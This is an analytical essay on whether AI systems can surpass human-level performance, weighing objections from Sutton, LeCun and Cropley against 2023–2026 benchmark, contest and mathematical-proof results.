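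Steven Byrnes, whose 2020 post contained the fullest early argument for a ceiling, still doubted in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models would lead to superintelligence. People developed language, science and technology over thousands of years without being given training text, and he did not expect language models to do the same. But he thought that researchers would eventually find an algorithm closer to the one the brain uses, and that it might then take very little further work to turn an unimpressive system into a superintelligent one. In February 2026 he was still writing about superintelligence that would not come from language models. On this view a ceiling on language models is bad for safety, because the dangerous system would arrive suddenly and derive little from the models people were used to.

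Yann LeCun's position had hardly changed. In September 2026 he still made the subhuman claim, calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

### A formula for creativity

One restatement of the objection left RL out altogether. David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, argued in a November 2025 paper that language models cannot be more creative than an average person. A creative product has to be both effective and new, so he scored each quality from 0 to 1 and multiplied the scores. For a language model he took the effectiveness of a continuation to be its probability *p*, and its novelty to be 1 − *p*. This gives

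$$C = p\,(1-p)\;\le\;\tfrac14$$

with the maximum at *p* = ½. Cropley placed a score of 0.25 at about the boundary between amateur and professional work.

The algebra is right, but the argument depends on treating probability as a measure of quality. If a model has learned to imitate people who think Sydney is Australia's capital, Cropley's formula would rate Sydney as a more effective answer than Canberra. After reinforcement learning with a proof checker, probability tracks what passes the check, and the formula then lowers the model's score for being reliable. If the model finds a valid proof that no person has written and gives it a probability of 0.9, the formula scores the proof at 0.09, because it measures novelty by how improbable the proof is under the model, not by whether people had already written it.

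The formula also fails for anything longer than one choice. If a model writes 100 tokens, each with a probability of ½, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ and a score of practically zero, even though every token had the highest possible score. The comparison with average people also uses two different measurements, because nobody calculates a person's creativity from the probability of their next word.

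The investor Martin Casado suggested a somewhat higher limit in June 2026, writing that models may stay "a B+ player".

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the older reply that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. That answers the claim about the training target, but it doesn't address Sutton's complaint about frozen weights or Sutskever's about generalisation.

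### Work that nobody can check quickly

People who make the narrow-gains claim accept that models have improved at mathematics and programming. Patel reminded Sutton that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the same training couldn't work elsewhere. Sutton replied, "The math problems are different." He argued that a computer can find a proof by itself, by working out the consequences of known rules, but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

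He made the point more precisely to Sequoia Capital. In Go, a program can compute exactly what position each move leads to, and a formal proof system likewise shows what each step does to a proof. In most of life, an agent would first have to learn what its actions do and then plan with what it had learned. Sutton said that no system yet did both, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, part of Silver's own work, is one. It started without the rules of its games, learned to predict what mattered for playing them and planned with those predictions. It does not meet Javed's further condition that the system also discover its own abstractions, such as treating a flight between two cities as one step.

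Another difficulty, besides the missing rulebook, is delay. Silver and Sutton give many examples of rewards the world could supply, but some take a long time to arrive. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in 10,400 steps, and each step had to wait for its attempts to be scored. The table shows how long 10,400 steps would take for some of Silver and Sutton's examples, based on a rough guess at the wait for each score.

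| Task | Source of the score | Wait for a score | Time for 10,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker | 1 minute | 7 days |
| Improving a cake recipe | Someone who eats the cake | 2 hours | 2.4 years |
| Teaching Spanish | An exam | 3 months | 2,600 years |
| Developing a drug | A clinical trial | 5 years | 52,000 years |

Running many attempts at once doesn't shorten these times, because each step depends on the results of the previous one. Silver and Sutton accept that waiting for physical results, such as those of drug trials, may slow AI self-improvement.

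Sutton's answer to long waits is temporal difference learning, a method he invented. The agent learns a value function *V*, which estimates how likely it is to succeed from its present situation *s*. When an action leads to a new situation *s*′, the change in the estimate serves as an immediate reward:

$$\delta = V(s')-V(s)$$

If capturing a piece raises a chess player's estimated chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, the move earns +0.30 immediately rather than when the game ends. Patel asked about a start-up that pays off only after ten years, and Sutton said that the same process would reward each sign of progress along the way. He added that an agent learns from everything it observes, and that reward is a small part of this.

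This would shorten the times in the table, perhaps greatly, but only if the estimates are right. A chess program can correct its value function against millions of finished games, but someone starting companies sees very few of them through to the end, so a wrong idea of what counts as progress could go uncorrected for years. The claim is therefore strongest where outcomes are slow and rare and no good simulation exists.

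Training on checkable problems would be less of a limitation if the skills learned there carried over to everything else. Sutton thinks they don't. He told Patel that the standard training method finds a solution to the training problems but doesn't favour solutions that also work on new ones. When models do generalise well, he believes it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. Patel pointed to programming assistants, which had moved from writing code that merely worked towards designs that engineers like. Researchers' adjustments could explain that improvement too, but the gains would still have spread, which the narrow-gains claim denies.

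Experiments from 2025 suggest that gains from reinforcement learning (RL) in one subject spread partly to others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on mathematics. The versions trained with RL also improved in other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that RL in one subject readily helped with mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pre-training text. Logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables are less common in that text, and models needed RL on each of these subjects to improve at it.

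These results count against the view that RL teaches only the subject it is applied to. They also suggest that transfer to other subjects depends on what a model has already learned from human text, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train models without that text. But both studies measured improvement over a starting model, mostly on questions that a program can score. A model could pass every such test and still be no better at judging which drug to develop than the people whose writing it learned from.

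## What "human level" can mean

Most versions of the objection set the limit at "human level" without specifying which humans. The phrase can refer to several standards, and a system may far exceed one while falling well short of another.

| Yardstick | Whom the system has to match | In mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | An adult picked at random | Can work out a percentage but has forgotten most algebra |
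| Typical professional | The median person who does the work for a living | Teaches a university course |
| Best specialist | The ablest person in one field | Wins a Fields Medal |
| Every specialist at once | The best specialist in each field, all in one system | Is a leading number theorist, geometer, lawyer and chemist |
| Humanity over years | Everyone who works on a problem, with their libraries, instruments and institutions | Proved Fermat's last theorem after some 350 years |

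Definitions of AGI vary just as widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several. Gary Marcus's requires resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", while another requires an AI to have every human cognitive skill to a higher degree than the smartest people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard.

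*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, defines depth more exactly, ranking systems by the share of people they outperform. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults fluent in English. Each level has a narrow version, for systems that do one well-defined task, and a general version.

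The scale is vaguer about breadth. A general system must reach its level on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or specify a percentage. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the scale for treating generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees of it instead.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert survey, uses a much stricter condition. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that outperformed the best person alive in every occupation but one would not qualify. The skill required within each occupation is less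 demanding, since up to a tenth of professionals could still be better than the system. The median expert's date of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, is a forecast of when a system will meet this unusual combination of conditions.

### A cap that no individual reaches

People specialise, so a system that only equals the best specialist in each field is better overall than any of them. In this example, with invented scores, the system never beats anyone at their own subject:

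| | Law | Chemistry | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 95 | 20 | 25 | 47 |
| Chemist | 15 | 95 | 40 | 50 |
| Programmer | 20 | 30 | 95 | 48 |
| System equal to each specialist | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The result doesn't depend on the numbers. If *s*(*i*,*f*) is person *i*'s score in field *f*, and there are *F* fields, then

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_f \max_i s(i,f)\;\ge\;\max_i \frac{1}{F}\sum_f s(i,f)$$

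The left side is the system's average across fields, and the right side is the highest average of any one person. They are equal only if one person is the best, or joint best, in every field. A cap at human level in each field therefore doesn't rule out a system that no human matches overall.

A system that just beat the median person in every mental faculty would also be more consistently able than most people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing systems on ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and comparing the results with people's. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The real share is higher because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, but most people would still fall short of the median in at least one.

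### Speed, cost and reliability

Speed affects how useful a system is, even when the quality of its work stays the same. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a scenario in which a large number of AGIs run at 100 times human speed. At that rate, a system no better than a good researcher at any single step could do in a month what would take the researcher more than eight years.

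Counting cost can change whether a model qualifies as human level. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, François Chollet's original set of grid puzzles, while people averaged 64.2 percent. But o3 cost about $200 a puzzle, whereas ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the tests, put the cost of its human testers at $17, including a fee for turning up. The Forecasting Research Institute's condition allows up to five times the human cost, or $85 here, so o3 would have failed it despite beating the average person on accuracy.

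Reliability matters because an average score can hide rare but serious errors. A human translator who is slightly clumsy in every contract could earn the same average score as a system that translates 49 contracts excellently and invents a clause in the fiftieth. A law firm would hire only the human translator.

Some definitions combine these measures. FutureSearch asks when AI could automate most purely cognitive work "at better quality, speed, and cost than humans", though it admits that this definition only loosely fits what some of the forecasters it compares had in mind.

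### One score, two verdicts

ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The launch table listed two human scores: 60 percent for the average participant, and 100 percent for a panel in which each puzzle was solved by at least two people. A system that scores 80 percent is above human level by the first figure and below it by the second.

The 100 percent human score is a group result, and the way the puzzles were chosen guarantees it. For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) paid 407 people to try candidate puzzles and kept only those that at least two people had solved, wholly or in part. The average participant attempted about 33 items, while the set used to score models has 120 puzzles. According to ARC Prize, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle. If ten people each independently have a 60 percent chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of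 them will solve it 99.8 percent of the time, but a particular one of them has practically no chance of solving all 120.

*H-ARC* (2024) found a similar gap on the original puzzles. About ten people recruited online tried each puzzle, and 98.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. The average person's score was far lower.

The average human score depends on which items are counted and how the results are averaged. Chollet and colleagues report a success rate of 62 percent on all the items they tried out. On the final puzzles, the rate is 66 percent averaged over attempts and 75 percent averaged over puzzles. Participants might have done better with more time. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, which gave them a reason to skip hard ones.

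The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each. In 2026, 7 of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. Suppose a system solves five problems completely and gets nothing for the sixth, for a total of 35 out of 42. That is usually enough for a gold medal, which goes to about one contestant in twelve. The system would be far better than the average adult and better than most of the contestants, who are among the best young mathematicians in their countries, but it would score below at least the seven who had perfect scores.

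Even a perfect score would not be "superhuman" on Morris and colleagues' scale, because the system would beat 659 contestants and tie with the other seven. A test on which some people get full marks can show that a system has reached their level, but not that it is better than they are. The result is also weak evidence of how the system compares with professional mathematicians, who don't take part, or of how fast it is, unless it keeps to the contestants' limit of nine hours.

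### When the yardstick moves

*A Definition of AGI* says the criteria for AGI "continually shift" as systems master tasks that once seemed to require human intelligence. Some of these shifts make the standard harder to meet, and others make it easier.

ARC Prize has used both a nominal human baseline and the most able people as its standard. Chollet and colleagues describe the o3 preview of late 2024 as "surpassing the nominal human baseline for the first time" on ARC-AGI-1. In the same paper, they fault ARC-AGI-1 for failing to capture "the full spectrum of human fluid intelligence", since people at the upper end could solve more than 97 percent of it. The move to the higher standard wasn't simply a reaction to o3, because they had begun work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021 and had other complaints, such as that brute-force search could solve about half of ARC-AGI-1's puzzles.

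ARC Prize adopted an easier human standard in 2026 for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that scores systems on how many actions they need compared with people. The baseline for each level was at first the second-best human player, but ARC Prize switched to the median player after people had submitted nearly a million scorecards. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that luck had too much influence on the best runs and that the baseline "now reflects more typical human play". If the second-best player needed 40 actions and the median player 60, a system that needs 60 used to fall short and now matches the baseline. The change, together with a higher cap on the score for each level, raised scores by only half a percentage point, but a score of 100 percent now means typical human efficiency instead of nearly the best.

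People who announce superhuman AI change the standard of comparison too. In 2023, Morris and colleagues called AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, superhuman because it was better than the world's top scientists at working out a protein's shape from its sequence. But scientists with laboratories and enough time can determine the shape by experiment, and researchers use those results to check AlphaFold's predictions.

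For general systems, the 2023 percentiles were relative to "a sample of adults who possess the relevant skill". In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier scale, proposed using "a demographically representative sample of adults" with at least a secondary education. For programming, that would replace the typical programmer with the typical adult, who can't program. The change is partly due to a difference in subject, since the new tests are meant for basic faculties such as attention, which have no separate group of skilled practitioners. Still, language models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, and the 50th percentile is now easier to reach in many fields because of the new definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that there is no set procedure for revising the 2023 levels, which leaves changes to the laboratory's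 discretion.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), accuses OpenAI of changing the meaning of AGI from a machine equivalent to a human mind to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as its 2018 charter puts it. The charter came out two years before GPT-3, so it can't have been a response to the success of large language models. The older meaning was not uniform, since Mark Gubrud, in the first known use of the term in 1997, already mentioned usefulness in industrial and military operations.

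Vallor's argument about the word "superhuman" is stronger. She thinks it should mean having human qualities, including feeling and moral intelligence, to a greater degree than humans do. She points out that if speed at one task were enough, the Colossus codebreaking computer was already superhuman in the Second World War. But the imitation objection is about what systems can do, so a model's performance could refute it even if the model weren't superhuman in Vallor's sense.

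### Intelligence as a collective achievement

Others reject the comparison with individuals altogether. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (February 2026), the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger argue that no scientist or artist works alone. Discoveries depend on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and language itself took thousands of years of joint effort. Groups can outperform their best members when they communicate well and have different points of view. In their view, an AI that beats one person at an exam has therefore outperformed only a small part of human intelligence. They add that models learn from a narrow sample of humanity, since about 80 percent of online content is in ten of more than 7,000 languages.

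Researchers at Google take a similar view of people. ixo's *How intelligence actually works in the real world* quotes them as writing that "it is unclear what we even mean by 'human scale'", because human intelligence is already collective. But they differ on AI, and expect progress to come from many human and artificial minds working together. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger write that AI systems process information in isolation. That describes a single chatbot conversation fairly well, but developers can also have many copies of a model divide up a task and check one another's work.

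Cooperation doesn't guarantee good results for machines or people. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) argues that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity, and cites the diminishing returns of academic research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well.

The collective argument is right that outperforming every individual is different from outperforming humanity. A model that outscores every chemist on an exam might still be unable to replace the field of chemistry, with its laboratories and decades of accumulated corrections. This is a reason to add a higher standard, but the lower ones still matter because an employer choosing between a person and a program compares those two, and the person also draws on what humanity has learned. The higher standard can be tested too, for example with a mathematical problem that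 specialists have failed to solve for decades.

### Choosing a yardstick for a prediction

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI "has already been achieved". Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that there is no universally accepted definition against which to check such a claim. Predictions that AI will stop at human level have the same problem. Anyone who chooses a definition of "human level" after seeing the result can make most of these predictions appear either right or wrong.

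In fairness, a prediction should be judged by the standard the speaker stated at the time, even if another now seems more sensible. If the speaker stated none, the prediction should be judged twice, once against the typical professional (or the typical competitor in a contest) and once against the best specialist. For example, suppose someone predicted only that AI would never surpass people at Olympiad mathematics. If a system scored 35 points in 2026, the prediction would be wrong when judged against the typical competitor, but not against the best.

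## What models did against human comparisons, 2023 to 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the longest continuous record of progress. It combines scores from many tests into one number per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. The index has no human score, so it measures how fast models improved but not how they compare with people.

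Indexes of this kind estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In a related index for mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly to be

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Because easy and hard questions share one scale, the index can keep rising after models get nearly everything right on the older tests.

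### Before and after reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained with RL to reason at length. The table compares the rate of progress before and after that release, using scores from Epoch AI. Scores for GPT-6 Astra come from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

| Period | Start | End | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 3 |
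| September 2024 to September 2026 | o1-preview, 135.8 | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | 15 |
| June 2024 to February 2025, without reasoning models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | GPT-4.5, 137.6 | 11 |

Epoch's editions differ slightly, and in one where Astra scores 167, the second rate is nearly 16. By late 2026, the best score on Globaia, a site that displays Epoch's data, was 174, in an edition where GPT-4 scores only 122.

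The first two rows suggest that RL sped up progress, which became about five times as fast once developers began to use it heavily. The last row weakens that conclusion, because models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning also improved quickly after mid-2024, by 7 to 14 points a year allowing for the uncertainty in GPT-4.5's score. When Epoch fits one straight line to all the record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it gets 6 points a year, against 14 for reasoning models. The contrast is still large, but about half as large as the first two rows imply.

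The timing doesn't quite fit either, because another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration in the best score to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Developers then used more RL, had models write out their reasoning, and spent more computing power on each answer, all within a few months of one another. They also kept training new models with more computing power and different data, as they had before 2024.

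DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a better-controlled comparison because they share a base model and therefore had the same pre-training. V3 scores 133.1 on the index, and R1, which came out less than a month later, scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is roughly a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate, and it must come from what DeepSeek did after pre-training or from how the models answer. R1 learned partly from worked examples and writes much longer answers, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

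The gains may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and all three draw mainly on programming and mathematics. Progress followed a single linear trend on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may support the claim that the gains are narrow, but a lack of checkable answers can't explain the result, because a program scores WeirdML too. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't aimed their RL at such restricted conditions, and cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

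### Exams and contests

GPT-4 best shows what imitation alone had achieved by March 2023. OpenAI's technical report put it in about the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that this comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing. He estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and near the 48th on the essays when compared with July test takers.

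Almost none of this exam ability came from later training. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's base model averaged 73.7 percent and the version trained on human preferences averaged 74.0 percent. Next-token prediction had produced a model that performed about as well as a typical bar exam candidate. GPT-4 did much worse at competitive programming, with a rating in the bottom 5 percent on the website Codeforces.

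Reasoning models changed this within two and a half years.

| Contest | System | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points | Gold medals began at 29 |
| Informatics Olympiad, 2024 problems | A version of o1 | 213 of 600 points | 49th percentile of contestants |
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model | 35 of 42 points each | Gold began at 35, and five students had 42 |
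| Informatics Olympiad, 2025 | OpenAI reasoning models | Gold-medal score | Five of 330 students did better |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | OpenAI models | 12 of 12 problems | The best university team solved 11 |

The conditions in 2024 favoured the machines. People translated the mathematical problems into a formal language for AlphaProof, which spent up to three days on some problems, while the students had nine hours for the whole contest. *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, which develops the proof-checking language Lean. In the Informatics Olympiad, a programming contest, o1 reached the 49th percentile with the students' limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it would have won gold, but much of that improvement came from using the contest's own tests to find which programs worked.

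In 2025 the systems kept to the students' time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. No simple program can check such proofs, so the results matter for the narrow-gains claim. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, and OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. OpenAI's researchers credited general-purpose RL rather than a method specific to the contest, though they published few details.

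People still won some contests. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025, contestants spent ten hours improving a solution to one optimisation problem. The programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, and OpenAI's entry came second. Programs score solutions to such problems automatically, so the result showed that automatic scoring did not yet guarantee that a model would outperform the best person.

### From set problems to unsolved ones

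School contests are weak evidence of how models compare with professional mathematicians. FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard problems with checkable answers, is a better test. In a 2025 competition, Epoch gave teams of mathematicians four and a half hours to work on 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19 percent, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model, which solved 22 percent. Together, the teams solved 35 percent, counting every problem that at least one of them solved.

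Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems. The best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors affecting 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These corrections can explain only a little of the rise. If 42 percent of Tier 4 had been faulty and the best model in July 2025 had failed every faulty problem, it would still have solved less than 9 percent of the sound ones. A more serious caveat is that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and has access to many of the problems.

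The people who wrote those problems knew the answers, so unsolved problems are a better test of whether models can go beyond what people know. The record on these is more uneven. On Epoch's set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, models solved two within a fixed budget. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Much larger claims followed in the autumn, and by early December 2026 outsiders had checked some far more thoroughly than others.

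| Claim | Date | Who made it | State of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | OpenAI, using an internal model | OpenAI published a formal proof, and mathematicians believe the result is correct |
| 722 mathematical manuscripts | 6 October | OpenAI, using an unreleased model | Many have formal proofs, while OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors |
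| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Levent Alpöge, with Claude | Independent specialists certified the formal proof |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | 20 November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI help | No outside check reported, and part of the evidence was unreleased |

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with the speed at some point becoming infinite in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can break down, along with a version written in Lean. The institute accepts several forms of the problem, and OpenAI's proof covers a fluid that starts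 at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force.

The scale of OpenAI's effort is one reason the result is harder to compare with human work than the headline suggests. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran its model on all six unsolved Millennium problems, with up to 10,000 copies working at once, for about 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes work alone produced 130 billion tokens and cost millions of dollars. At the reading speed LeCun assumed in his comparison with a child, one person would need about 2,200 years to read that much. A large organisation beat individual mathematicians to a solution for one of the six problems it tried.

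Mathematicians were also close to solving the problem themselves. Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, had worked on related questions for nearly a year using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions with its programming tool, which contained drafts of their work. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute affects the missing-knowledge claim because a model trained on unpublished drafts has information that isn't in the published literature.

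OpenAI said the model had been in training since late August and was much better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra. Neither claim shows how much the model learned from people's proofs and how much from RL.

Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the AI's 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could advance the field only after serious rewriting. A person who solves such a problem usually also explains the idea to others, so a model can be better than every mathematician at finding a proof but still worse than many of them at making one useful.

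The November paper by Alpöge and Buckmaster claims a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

#### The October manuscripts

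OpenAI's October release is difficult to assess because a count of successes, whether 722 significant results or Understanding AI's figure of 706, doesn't show how many problems the model attempted. The Erdős set does give a success rate, with two solutions from 68 problems, but its fixed budget makes it a poor guide to what a company can do with millions of dollars. Both results can be accurate if models solve only a small share of open problems at moderate cost but there are thousands of problems to try.

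#### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. The function's zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size differs from the standard estimate. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, where the real part is one half. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but checking examples can't prove it for infinitely many.

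Anthropic had earlier published a partial result about the zeta function that Claude found after being asked to prove the hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians examined that work. Alpöge worked on the full proof with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he could not yet fully explain.

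He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. No person could read that much with care, so confidence in it depends on the checking described in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which specialists had vetted, is the right one.
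2. The code compiles without errors, and dozens of people got the same result when they ran it.
3. The theorem proved at the end is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the exported proof.

The third check is essential because a valid proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Alpöge also claims a more general theorem, but the communities' certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that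 the institute's president noted that the prize rules date from before AI. The rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

This is the most demanding human comparison in the record, since the best number theorists had failed at the problem for 167 years. But a mathematician and a model produced the result together, and it isn't known whether either could have done it alone. Months earlier, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had also shared a proof, written without AI, with colleagues. Mathematicians were still working through his 900-page draft when Understanding AI reported on it. If his proof is correct, a person reached the same result at about the same time.

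The result still refutes any version of the objection on which language models can add nothing to what people know. It does not refute the imitation-only claim, because Claude relied on more than imitation and Lean could reject every false step. It also does not settle the narrow-gains claim, because formal mathematics has the most reliable checker of any subject.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. This 50 percent time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The next month, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, about eight doublings in the three years since GPT-4.

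METR's tests have since become too easy to measure further progress. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long, so the 17 hours that Globaia displays means little more than "at least 16". In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which lowered the figures for some recent models by up to 20 percent. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 predate that correction.

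A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR uses human time to measure difficulty and doesn't compare the quality of the model's work with the person's. A long horizon is therefore strong evidence against the subhuman claim for software, but it can't show that a model has passed the best programmers. It also provides little evidence about work whose quality is a matter of judgement, because programs score most of the tasks.

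### Fields without an automatic check

Creative writing is one such field. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by models with passages by writers from leading graduate programmes, all in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers did not know who had written each passage. When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality.

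The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, and the experts reversed their preference. They favoured the model by a wide margin for fidelity to the style and by a smaller one for the quality of the writing. Fine-tuning of this kind is pure imitation, with no score for success, so in this case more imitation took a model past trained professionals. However, the task suited the model, because it was competing with other people who were imitating the authors, in passages of at most 450 words. The study didn't test whether it could write a better book than the authors themselves.

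Forecasts can be checked against what happened, but only once the outcome is known. In ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people estimate the probabilities of future events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) and 0.101 for the best model. Models had already overtaken the typical member of the public.

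The best model in that comparison was GPT-4.5, although several reasoning models were far better at mathematics. This supports the narrow-gains claim, at least for the RL of that period. Systems built around language models did better in some tournaments. Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup. These results are more than a year old, and models have since improved enough that the gap to superforecasters may have narrowed or closed.

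Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The preprint comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Its donation test is particularly useful because it measures what people did rather than what they said they believed.

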